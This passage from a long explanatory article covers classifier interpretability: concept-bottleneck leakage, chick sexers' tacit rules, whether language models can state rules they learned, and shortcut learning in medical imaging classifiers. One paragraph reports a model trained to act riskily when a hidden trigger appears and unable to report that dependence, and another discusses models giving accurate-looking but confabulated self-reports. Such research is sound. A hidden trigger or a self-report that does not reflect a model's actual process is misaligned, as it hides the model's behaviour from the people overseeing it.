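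The bottleneck models lost little accuracy on X-rays. On birds, their error rates were 19.9 to 24.3 percent, compared with 17.5 percent for an ordinary network. The ordinary network didn't have the same concepts in readily usable form. Linear probes on it got about 9 percent of bird attributes wrong, while the bottleneck models got about 3 percent wrong. Koh and colleagues add that even an accurate probe doesn't show how to edit the activations to change only that concept.

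Concepts also offered some protection against shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 63 percent of the birds, and the bottleneck models misclassified 48 to 50 percent. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the attribute appears against many backgrounds and the background does little to predict it.

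Koh and colleagues trained both parts of one X-ray model together and gave the concepts little weight in the loss. When they replaced all the model's predicted concepts with the true ones, its error rose slightly, when correcting them should have lowered it. The grading part had apparently learned to use something in the concept scores other than the concepts.

### What else the scores contain

Researchers call this leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", because the name helps it predict "male". A network with leakage may predict every concept correctly and still use the scores to pass on other information, whereas in the joint reasoning shortcuts described earlier, the network misreads the properties.

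A concept score can carry information beyond the concept itself because it is usually a number between 0 and 1, not a plain yes or no. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using a data set that contained neither. The right answer was always no, so the true concepts could not help with any other task. But a second network that received only the two scores could tell odd digits from even ones with 69 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some digits look more like a 4 than others do and get slightly higher scores, which helps distinguish them.

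The first network had learned its concepts before anyone introduced the odd-or-even task, so training the parts separately doesn't prevent leakage. Training them together can make it much worse. Mahinpei and colleagues created a task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the answer was "yes" if at least two were true. Knowing only two of the concepts leaves the answer uncertain when one is true and the other false, which is half the time. A network given the true values of two concepts ranked a "yes" case above a "no" case 87.5 percent of the time. A bottleneck model with only those two concepts did so 99.9 percent of the time, because its scores for them also carried information about the third.

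Accuracy doesn't show whether a classifier uses the concepts found inside it. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) compared two models that predicted both the concepts and the classes with 100 percent accuracy on simple rendered images. The models differed only in how much weight the concepts had in training. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model lost no accuracy, but the other's accuracy fell to 67 percentage points below that of a predictor trained on the true concepts. A class predictor can rely on the difference between concept scores of 0.6 and 0.9, even though both count as a correct "yes", and replacing both with 1 removes that difference.

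Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by how much more information a score gives about the class than the true concept does, as a share of all the information needed to determine the class. If a concept is unrelated to the class but its score fully determines the class, the leakage is 1. Leakage can also be low because the classifier bypasses its concepts. Of four designs compared in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one had a leakage of only 0.002, while the others had 0.05 to 0.11, because it predicted the class from the image instead of from its concepts.

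*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses an obvious remedy, rounding each score to yes or no before the class predictor receives it. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) confirm that unrounded scores leak more, but find that models with rounded concepts are harder to train and often less accurate. They also report that current models often base a concept on the wrong part of the image even when they predict it accurately. Rounding doesn't fix that, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of rounded concepts can together carry unintended information even if the concepts are meaningless.

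### A case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake because the list of named concepts is almost never complete. For example, a model with no concept for scales will struggle to recognize reptiles unless the missing information reaches the class predictor another way.

He trained two models to identify birds, giving each only 22 named attributes. The first used nothing else and was right 47.6 percent of the time. The second also had 500 unnamed units and was right 73.3 percent of the time. It predicted the named attributes almost as well as the first and improved more when he corrected them. This required a training penalty for mistakes the model made after the true attributes had been inserted. With the penalty, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily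 weighted inputs for each species, nearly the same as two copies of the first model trained from different starting weights. Without it, they shared only 2.0.

This is good evidence that leakage doesn't have to stop a model from using its named concepts, and that the harm Parisini and colleagues measured is avoidable. It is weaker support for the model's explanations. A birdwatcher could correct the wing color and see the prediction change, but the extra 26 percentage points of accuracy depend on units whose meaning nobody has established. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the named concepts only partly explain such a model's decisions, but replies that the strict model's explanations are also partial and come with far more mistakes.

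## Whether a classifier can state its own rule

Researchers can ask a human expert how she decides, but she may not be able to tell them. The best-known example is the chick sexer, who sorts day-old chicks by sex so that egg producers don't have to feed the males. Professional sexers sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98 percent accuracy, according to *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987). They look at each bird for less than a second. Horsey writes in *The art of chicken sexing* that sexers often say they have no idea how they decide. He quotes one sexer who said of a chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

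Chick sexers learn in much the same way as a classifier trained on feedback. The five professionals Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed had learned by sorting live birds and having experts check their answers. Because there are only two classes, being told that an answer was wrong also gave them the correct label. None remembered seeing a simple diagram of what to look for. On average, they estimated that it took them 2.4 months to reach 95 percent accuracy and more than three years, sorting about a million birds a year, to reach their best.

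### One minute of instruction

To find out what sexers look at, Biederman and Shiffrar gave 18 pictures of chicks' genital regions to Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. They asked him to circle the part that mattered. He circled a bump the size of a pinhead, which sexers call the bead. Biederman and Shiffrar then noticed that the bead bulged outwards in males and was flat or hollow in females. When they showed Carlson a sketch of this difference, he agreed that it distinguished the sexes.

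They tested the rule on students and faculty members who had never sexed a chick. These novices first sorted the 18 pictures without feedback. Half of them then spent about a minute reading a sheet describing where to find the bead and its shape in each sex, and everyone sorted the pictures again in a new order. Accuracy rose from 60.5 to 84 percent in the group that read the instructions and fell from 59.0 to 54.1 percent in the group that did not.

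The professionals scored only 72 percent on the same pictures. The pictures came from 1940s articles that illustrated rare and difficult types, and a sexer can't press on a picture to see how the bead changes shape. Biederman and Shiffrar calculate that if the pictures had reflected how common each type is, the professionals would have scored 84.1 percent and the instructed novices 89.8 percent.

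The pattern of mistakes is more informative than the scores. Before the instructions, the novices' accuracy on each picture correlated at only 0.21 with the professionals' accuracy. Afterwards, the correlation was 0.82, so the two groups now found the same pictures difficult. All five professionals, for example, misjudged a female whose bead looked rounded from the camera's angle. This suggests that their judgments depended on the bead's shape, whether or not they could have said so.

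An expert can therefore follow, at least approximately, a rule that she doesn't state. But the sexers explained more than the story usually implies. They said they looked at the bead, and some described males as "round" and females as "pointy". They also said they matched birds to remembered types, and one sexer counted 45 types for each sex. Biederman and Shiffrar think the sexers use these remembered types for the rare birds whose bead shape is unclear. If so, the rule on the sheet covers most birds but leaves out part of what the sexers took years to learn.

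Horsey sees nothing unusual in this, since people can't say how they recognize a chair or a tiger either. He argues that people rely on specific cues even when they seem to perceive a thing as a whole. For example, when experimenters asked people whether a word named a flower and then showed them "rows", which sounds like "rose", they often said yes. They must have been converting the letters into sounds without noticing, yet most readers believe they recognize whole words at a glance. So people's accounts of their own judgments can be wrong as well as incomplete.

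Researchers can also extract rules from a neural classifier that doesn't state any. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with language models fine-tuned to sort texts into two classes. They built rules from variables in the models' activations that they could name with a word. Across six tasks, a rule with a single variable reproduced 76.7 percent of a classifier's decisions on average, and a rule with 16 variables reproduced 88.8 percent. As with the chicks, a short rule covers most cases, and the rest may need a longer rule or may not follow any rule.

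### GPT-3 and GPT-4

An image classifier that outputs only class scores cannot describe its rule. A language model can sort texts and also answer questions about how it sorts them. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) ran an early test of whether a model that can sort texts by a rule can also describe that rule. They did most of the work by mid-2023, mainly on GPT-3, a model from 2020.

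Each input was a string of five words or numbers, and the model had to label it "True" or "False" according to a hidden rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'" or "contains a digit". To check that the model followed this rule and not a similar one, Sherburn and colleagues also used altered inputs. In one, they misspelled "receive" as "recieve", and in another they replaced "paris" with "parisian".

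After fine-tuning, GPT-3 classified both ordinary and altered inputs with over 90 percent accuracy for ten kinds of rule. When the researchers asked it to state the rules, it stated none correctly, even though they would have accepted any rule that matched its behavior. When given a choice between a correct and an incorrect statement, it did better than chance on only about half of the rules.

GPT-3 might have failed because it was unclear what kind of answer the researchers wanted. They therefore trained it on correct statements of nine kinds of rule and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each kind. Its statements were still never correct for seven of the ten kinds, and more than 15 percent were correct for only one.

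GPT-4 did much better without any fine-tuning. Given 64 labeled examples in its prompt, it stated the rule correctly 72 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for GPT-3 under the same conditions. These figures are averages over the three rules each model classified best, so they don't mean that GPT-4 could state 72 percent of all the rules.

Both models had labeled examples in their prompts when they stated a rule, including the fine-tuned GPT-3, which had 32. GPT-4 could have worked out the rule from those examples without using whatever process had produced its labels. A model that has learned a rule only through changes to its weights has no examples to work from, so its ability to state the rule needs separate evidence.

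### Rules learned from a prompt

*Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, October 2026) measured how far a model's predictions and its stated rule can differ when it learns both from the same prompt. Each item had a label, "HELP" or "HURT", and seven or eight features, each low, medium or high. A hidden rule determined the label from at most four features. For example, an item might help only if feature 1 was medium or high and feature 5 was low or medium. Other rules required at least one condition to hold, or at least a certain number of them.

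The models received 100 or 200 labeled examples. Liu and colleagues enumerated the possible rules to check that only one fit the examples. This was true in 47 of 48 tasks with 100 examples and in all 48 with 200. If a model stated the wrong rule, ambiguous data was therefore very unlikely to be the reason, though it could have been in the odd-sum task.

Four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters labeled new items with 67 to 83 percent accuracy. When the researchers had the models state the rule and then applied that rule to new items, accuracy was only 50 to 63 percent (chance is 50 percent). On the same items, the stated rules gave the wrong label for 32 to 39 percent of those the models had labeled correctly.

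In their statements, the models consistently listed too many features as relevant. They averaged 6.6 to 7.5, which is nearly all of them, and never identified exactly the right set. Even one needless condition can make a rule much less accurate. Adding "feature 2 must be high" to the rule about features 1 and 5, for example, makes it reject about two thirds of the items that help. The models generally did much better when they received the correct rule, so difficulty in applying rules doesn't explain the gap. Asking them to reason step by step or revise their statements didn't reliably help.

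The models' accuracy of 67 to 83 percent is well below what the correct rule would give. A model could reach it by comparing each new item with similar examples, or by giving every feature a rough weight. The results therefore don't show that the models had learned the rules but couldn't state them. Predicting labels and stating a rule may both be imperfect ways of using the examples, with prediction the better of the two.

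Liu and colleagues next fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 3,000 tasks of this kind, using rules that required a certain number of conditions. The table shows its results on new rules of that type. A stated rule counted as correct only if it labeled the possible items, or a large sample of them, the same way as the true rule.

| Training | Correct predictions | Correct rule statements |
|---|---|---|
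| None | 64% | 0% |
| Rule statements only | 50% | 96% |
| Rule statements and predictions | 98% | 97% |

The model trained only to state rules could work out nearly every rule from the examples, but its predictions were no better than guessing. It may have become less likely to answer with a single label, but whatever the cause, being able to state the rules did not improve its predictions. A model trained on both tasks learned to do both, and could also do them with the two other types of rule. Its high scores don't show that it used the rules it stated to make its predictions, because it was trained on both tasks together and could have learned a separate method for each.

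### Acting on a rule in a text game

Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) compared models with people in Hero's Journey, a set of text games they released that June. In one game, a warrior has to defeat the guardian of a castle with the right weapon. The guardian's class determines the weapon's size, and the guardian's role determines its color. The player has to infer this rule from accounts of earlier warriors, then travel to the armory, buy a weapon and face the guardian. In other games, the hidden rule determines which steps to take and in what order.

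A player could also succeed by trying every weapon, so Zheng and colleagues multiplied the success rate by a measure of efficiency. If trying everything would take n attempts and the player succeeds on attempt t, efficiency is (n/t − 1)/(n − 1). With nine weapons, efficiency is 1 for success on the first attempt, 0.25 on the third, and 0 on the ninth. They separately asked each player to describe the rule, and a language model graded the descriptions. Its grades agreed with those of two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

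Seven people took part, and on average they beat the strongest of six models by 13 percent on efficient success and 30 percent on stating the rule. People who stated the rule well usually also played efficiently, and the correlation between the two scores was 0.85 for people and 0.54 for models. Some models, most visibly Gemini 3.1 Flash, stated almost nothing correct about the rule but still played fairly well, and better than people whose descriptions were equally poor.

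Zheng and colleagues found signs that these models, unlike the chick sexers, were copying weapons named in the accounts of earlier warriors. The accounts sometimes mention the weapon the player needs, and there are few weapons to choose from, so a model can do fairly well by copying. In one game, the two models tested this way played best when they received only some of the accounts and did worse with the full set. Copying would produce this pattern, since a model given more accounts has more weapons to choose among. The models probably had no unstated rule, at least in that game.

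Seven people are too few for a precise comparison, and several of the models were small or low-cost versions. Neither these results nor those of Liu and colleagues show how well the strongest models of late 2026 state the rules they learn from a prompt.

### Rules learned through the weights

Language models can sometimes state a rule that they learned entirely through training, with no examples in the prompt. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) trained models on separate pieces of evidence that together revealed something the training text never stated. It reports that models trained only on pairs of inputs and outputs could define the function that connected them and compute its inverse. Models trained on the results of individual coin flips could say whether the coin was biased.

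In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for what had changed inside a model that could do this. They trained Gemma 3 12B with adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. In one task, the model learned to predict the outputs of a function such as 3x + 2, which the prompts referred to only by a meaningless code name. In another, it learned to choose the safer of two options.

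In most of the tasks, the adapter had learned to add vectors that lay along nearly the same direction, whatever the text. When Wang and colleagues replaced the adapter with a single trained vector added to the activations, the model still described what it had learned. For a model trained to choose safely, the words most closely associated with the vector included "cautious" and "lowering".

They suggest that the original model already represented caution, or the function, in a form it could use for many purposes, and that training only had to direct the activations towards that representation. If so, the feedback selected a concept that the model had acquired from text, along with its connections to words and calculations, rather than creating a new one. This would explain why the model could describe the rule, and it would also mean that a network trained on feedback alone could not be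 expected to do the same.

Wang and colleagues trained a model to choose risky options when the prompt contained a trigger and safe ones otherwise. The model did this almost perfectly on new examples, but it could not reliably report that its behavior depended on a trigger.

### Random preferences

A rule made of random numbers is less likely to match a ready-made concept. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 characters who each chose between two products of one kind, such as apartments. Five random weights between −100 and 100 determined how much a character liked or disliked each feature of the product. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 50 choices per character and never showed it the weights.

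Plunkett and colleagues then asked GPT-4o, in separate conversations, how heavily it weighed each feature when choosing for a character. Its answers correlated at 0.54 with the weights that best explained its choices. For a copy that had not learned the characters' choices, the correlation was 0.10, so common sense about apartments could not explain the result. After they trained GPT-4o to report its weights correctly for half of the characters, the correlation for the other half rose to 0.74. They take no position on whether GPT-4o was introspecting.

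*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, October 2026) uses the same kind of task to examine what happens inside such a model. The models learned to choose between two products, a two-class classification, from label feedback alone. For example, suppose Gregor Samsa is buying a washing machine and gives noise a weight of −100 and capacity a weight of 50. Each feature is scored from 0 to 1. A machine with noise 0.2 and capacity 0.4 scores −20 + 20 = 0, and one with noise 0.6 and capacity 1 scores −60 + 50 = −10. Samsa prefers the first, and the training data contain only that choice.

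Atkinson and colleagues inferred a model's effective weights from its choices. The decision score is the correlation between these inferred weights and the true weights, and it measures how well the model learned the task. The self-report score is the correlation between the inferred weights and the weights the model reports. A model that has learned the wrong weights can therefore get a high self-report score if it reports the weights it actually uses.

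They trained an adapter on Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, and tested it at two points in training:

| Training steps | Decision score | Self-report score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

After 1,000 steps, the model chose well but described its choices poorly. By 3,000 steps, its choices were slightly better and its descriptions were much better, even though it had never received feedback on its descriptions. Someone who tested the model at 1,000 steps would have concluded that it could follow the preferences but not state them.

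The result depends on the model and on how it answers. Smaller Qwen3 models also learned to choose well, with decision scores of about 0.9, but their self-reports never became accurate. Two of them tended to report the reverse of how they chose, which the researchers can't fully explain. Of two Gemma 4 models, only the larger learned to report accurately, and its decision and self-report scores rose together, without the delay.

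The low score of 0.25 also came from a model that had to answer immediately. When Atkinson and colleagues let Qwen3-32B reason before answering, in a check they ran only once, its self-reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. Reasoning may have let it work through some imagined choices and describe their pattern.

### Where the preferences are stored

To find out what had changed between the two points in training, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter's layers in sequence. The effects appeared five to six layers earlier, out of 64, in the model that reported accurately than in the one that did not. The learned preferences had apparently moved to earlier layers. The researchers suggest that the model already has parts that put information into words, and that the preferences must be available early enough for those parts to use. Information that appears later can still determine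 a choice between A and B.

They tested this idea on Qwen3-14B, a 40-layer model that could not report accurately after ordinary training. Its reports improved markedly when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, but its self-report scores were around zero or negative when they trained only later layers. The position of the trainable weights might therefore explain the improvement, since their number doesn't.

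A model could still report its preferences accurately without consulting whatever produces its choices, for example if training had stored the same preferences twice. Atkinson and colleagues looked for evidence of a shared cause in three steps:

1. They taught the model a new character with a small additional adapter. They did this once on top of the version from step 1,000 and once on top of the version from step 3,000, using the same data.
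2. They turned each small adapter up gradually from zero to full strength and calculated how much each part of it contributed to the model's choices. They then did the same for its self-reports.
3. They compared the two sets of contributions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions for both tasks.

For 32 characters, the average similarity was 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in those that did not. In the accurate reporters, layer 38 contributed most to both the self-reports and the choices. In the others, layer 38 contributed most to the self-reports and layer 49 to the choices.

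These contributions are estimates, so the researchers also intervened directly. They kept the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest, and tested the model on the other task. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. This is good evidence that these models' choices and descriptions depended on many of the same weights.

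The measure separates groups of models better than individual ones. Similarity varied widely among accurate reporters, and some scored no higher than inaccurate ones. Atkinson and colleagues mention that an accurate reporter with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", whose description is true but doesn't come from the process it describes. They studied only adapters and simple five-weight rules, so it is unclear whether the measure would work for a rule that people could not easily write down.

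### Understanding or a second skill

Stating a rule and following it are separable skills. The sexers could sort chicks without fully explaining how they did it, while the novices could repeat the rule after a minute but could not have sorted well enough to work in a hatchery. More extreme still, the model that Liu and colleagues trained only on statements could state rules that it could not apply at all. A correct statement by itself is therefore weak evidence that a classifier understands what it is doing.

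A stated rule is better evidence if the statement and the classification have a common cause, which is why the work on random preferences matters. Qwen3-32B wasn't trained to describe its preferences, so it can't have learned to report them accurately from examples of reports about these characters. It could already describe preferences in general, and its descriptions became accurate once it could apply this ability to what it had learned. GPT-4o's improvement after training on correct reports is harder to interpret, because the training may have helped it use information it already had or taught it another way to arrive at the right numbers.

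One way to test a stated rule is to give it to another learner and see whether the same behavior results. Biederman and Shiffrar did this with their instruction sheet. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) did something similar with language models in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added a made-up word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, and trained only the numbers that represent the word, using examples of one kind of answer, such as one-sentence answers. Then they asked the model what the word meant and replaced the word in prompts with the model's description.

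Across seven kinds of answer, the made-up words produced an average of 92 percent of the intended change in behavior, and the model's descriptions of them produced 83 percent. The descriptions were accurate in the sense that they could mostly replace the training, although the experiment tested how a model writes rather than how it classifies.

An accurate description may still mean little to people. Gemma offered "lack" as one synonym for its word for single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request also shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers. English speakers don't use "lack" to mean "brief", so a person reading this description would not learn what the model was doing. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

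Brandom's demand for inference suggests also testing whether the learner can draw conclusions from the rule it states. The models in *Connecting the Dots* could do some of this, since computing an inverse means reasoning from an output back to its input. A model that has learned 3x + 2 from examples and can find which input gives 11 can do more than recite the rule. Similarly, a model that reports a strong dislike of noise should be able to calculate how much quieter the rejected washing machine would have to be for Samsa to choose it. The answer is more than 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1, and the model would have to combine both weights to find it.

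## Accurate medical classifiers whose basis was unknown

In several well-known medical cases, a network was very accurate but even its builders could not explain why. Some of these networks seem to have detected something in the patient's body that doctors had overlooked, while others had learned to tell hospitals apart.

### Sex from photographs of the retina

Eye doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease, but they cannot tell from the photograph whether the patient is a man or a woman. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients in UK Biobank, a British health study, and EyePACS, a US screening service for diabetic eye disease. On new patients from each source, the networks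 predicted sex with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97. This is the chance that a randomly chosen man gets a higher score for "male" than a randomly chosen woman. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking 1.

To locate the signal, the researchers made attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network's answer. Ophthalmologists who did not know what the networks were predicting examined the maps for 100 photographs. For sex, the maps mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) reports that 78 percent of the maps highlighted the disc and 71 percent the blood vessels. The disc and vessels are among the main landmarks of any retinal photograph, so the maps did little to narrow down the signal. The maps also came from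 separate, smaller networks, which may not have relied on the same features as the accurate ones.

Both test sets came from the same sources as the training data. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, report a stricter test. They trained a classifier on UK Biobank photographs using a Google tool that requires no programming. It identified sex correctly in 86.5 percent of new photographs from UK Biobank and 78.6 percent of 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Nearly all of the drop came from the 108 Moorfields eyes with disease at the fovea, the small pit in the retina that gives the sharpest vision. The classifier was correct for 69.4 percent of those eyes and 85.4 percent of the other 144.

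Korot and colleagues take the lower accuracy on diseased eyes as a sign that the fovea matters for predicting sex. That may be right, but a network trained mostly on healthy eyes could do worse on diseased ones for other reasons. The result for the other eyes is more informative because it shows that the signal carries over to another hospital. In one UK Biobank test image, the patient's recorded sex differed from their genetic sex, and the classifier's answer matched the genetic one. This is what we would expect if the classifier used an anatomical signal, though a single case is weak evidence.

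### Differences that doctors could learn

Yamashita and colleagues tried to find the signal by measuring features that eye doctors already knew. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that these measurements together predicted the sex of young adults with an AUC of 0.78. Women had more oval optic discs, for example, and their photographs had higher green and blue intensities. But Delavari and colleagues point out that Yamashita's group tested about 40 measurements on the same people without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual significance threshold, about two of 40 would pass by chance even if men's and women's eyes were identical.

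Delavari and colleagues used a network to suggest what to measure, in four steps:

1. They trained a convolutional network to predict sex, using 4,746 photographs for training and testing.
2. They studied visualizations of what influenced its answers and wrote down 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes.
3. They measured all 14 in 100 new photographs, and nine differed significantly.
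4. They measured those nine in another 400 photographs, and five differed again.

In men, the blood vessels had a greater total length, more branches and more nodes, and they covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that the averages for men and women were only 0.19 to 0.30 standard deviations apart, and that two of the five differences barely passed the threshold for significance.

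Differences of this size leave most of the best networks' accuracy, an AUC of 0.97, unexplained. If a measurement follows a bell curve in each sex and the averages are 0.30 standard deviations apart, it predicts sex with an AUC of only 0.58. Combining all five measurements would give about 0.65 if they were independent, but the real figure is probably lower because four of them describe the blood vessels and must overlap.

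When 26 ophthalmologists tried to tell men's retinas from women's, they did no better than chance or than 31 people without expertise. They improved greatly after a brief training session on the five differences. Like the novices who read the sheet on chick sexing, they could use a rule once someone had worked it out. But these experiments tested differences between men's and women's eyes, and did not establish that the network used those differences.

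Later studies have not fully explained how networks predict sex from retinal photographs. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* found that women's retinas are thinner than men's, even after adjusting for the length of the eye, but an ordinary photograph doesn't measure thickness directly. The study found no significant sex difference in the density of blood flow around the center of the retina. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, matched men and women with diabetic eye disease for age, ethnicity and severity, which makes it less likely that a network could predict sex from how sick the patients were.

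### Race from X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from several kinds of scan. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. Radiologists generally believe they cannot do this. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct, so it is not obvious what in an X-ray could correspond to it.

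The networks also worked at hospitals that had supplied none of their training data. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, used three large collections of chest X-rays. Networks trained on one collection and tested on another still identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98. The table lists some of the explanations the researchers tested.

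| Possible explanation | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body build | Predict race from body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density | Predict race from density and age, without the mammogram | 0.61 |
| Different rates of disease | Predict race from the diagnoses alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Several of these together | Predict race from age, sex, disease and body build | 0.64–0.65 |
| Bone density | Train on X-rays with the brightest areas dimmed | About 0.95 |
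| A mark in one part of the image | Blank out one ninth of each X-ray | 0.90–0.91 |

The low AUCs in the first four rows show that these properties alone predict race poorly. The high AUCs in the last two rows show that the networks could still predict race well without the feature the researchers had removed.

The signal seemed to be spread throughout the image. A network could predict race from a single square covering one ninth of the X-ray with an AUC of up to 0.88, although the bottom middle square gave only 0.60. Networks also did well on images that the researchers had filtered to leave only fine detail. The radiologists on the team could not tell that some of these images were X-rays.

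A signal this widespread could come from the body or from the way a machine takes or processes the image. Gichoya and colleagues found that networks still predicted race when all the training images came from one hospital or one type of equipment, which makes a simple difference between machines a less likely explanation. They could not rule out a combination of many small influences, including some nobody had recorded.

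Jabbour and colleagues had obtained an AUC of only 0.66 when predicting race from 1,296 chest X-rays, which Gichoya and colleagues suggest may be due to how that network was trained. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* tested networks on ultrasound videos of the heart. The networks predicted age and sex accurately at new institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and generalized poorly. The study concluded that they had predicted race through other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large samples of patients. This may not be true of X-rays, but it shows that success with one kind of scan doesn't guarantee success with another. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs*, report that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, so those predictions can't depend on a property of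 an image.

Banerjee and colleagues also trained a probe to predict race from the last hidden layer of a network that had learned to detect disease, and it reached an AUC of 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the racial group. They concluded that such networks are likely to use cues related to race in their medical decisions. The experiment does not establish this, because a probe doesn't show what the network's answers depend on. The finding is still a good reason to check whether a diagnostic network makes different mistakes for different groups, especially since a radiologist looking at the same scans could not spot the cause.

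### COVID-19 detectors that relied on the source of the X-ray

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that the training X-rays of infected patients came from one source and the rest from another, so any consistent difference between the sources also predicted the disease.

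DeGrave and colleagues reproduced the problem with 408 X-rays of infected patients, collected from scientific publications and websites, and more than 112,000 other X-rays from a single US hospital. Networks trained on these images did well on new images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. When they trained networks on the Spanish images instead, performance again fell on images from elsewhere, even though the infected and uninfected patients in the Spanish images came from the same region.

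Simpler networks had the same difficulty, so the size of the original ones was not the cause. The drop also remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted only the Spanish patients in whose X-rays a radiologist saw signs of the disease. This makes it less likely that the networks had learned real signs of COVID-19 that many infected patients in Spain did not have.

They then used three methods to find out what the networks relied on:

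- **Saliency maps**, which are similar to attention maps, sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted the corners of the image, arrows, and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side.
- **Image-generating networks** learned to make X-rays of uninfected patients resemble those of infected ones, and the reverse. They made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added and removed the side markers.
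- **Editing the X-rays** tested whether the markers affected the answer. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-ray and ran the detector again.

The most direct evidence came from swapping the markers between the infected and uninfected patients' X-rays. The swap raised the detector's odds that the uninfected patient had COVID-19 by a factor of about a million, and lowered the odds for the infected patient by a factor of about 280. To test whether any edit would have the same effect, the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of equal size. Only four of these had a larger effect than the marker on the uninfected patient's image, and none did on the infected patient's.

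Moving the shoulders to the top corners of an uninfected patient's X-ray raised the classifier's predicted odds of infection by a factor of about 700. Patients were in slightly different positions in the two sources of X-rays, and the classifier had learned to use this difference as a sign of disease.

Good performance at a new hospital doesn't rule out a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognize a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, at hospitals they had not trained on. If either was correlated with COVID-19 at both the training hospitals and the new ones, a detector could use it at both, so some of the performance that remained at new hospitals may not have come from signs of disease. The researchers concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

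### Checking for other shortcuts

*AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes earlier work by Zech and colleagues in which pneumonia classifiers, like the COVID-19 detectors, learned to recognize the source of an X-ray and based their predictions partly on it. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found few COVID-19 models fit for clinical use. The paper adds that more training data does not necessarily help.

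Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before training a diagnostic network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one kind of difference, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate infected patients' X-rays from the rest, that difference is available as a shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available collection assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Those three collections may still contain shortcuts that the method did not test for.

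Skin-cancer classifiers can go wrong in a similar way. A doctor who finds a mole suspicious may mark it with ink or place a ruler next to it, so a classifier can learn from the training photographs to treat ink and rulers as signs of cancer. Comparing the classifier's answers for the same mole with and without the ink tests for this directly. The microscope artifact in the skin-cancer study described earlier was the same kind of shortcut.

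### Clever Hans and the opposite problem

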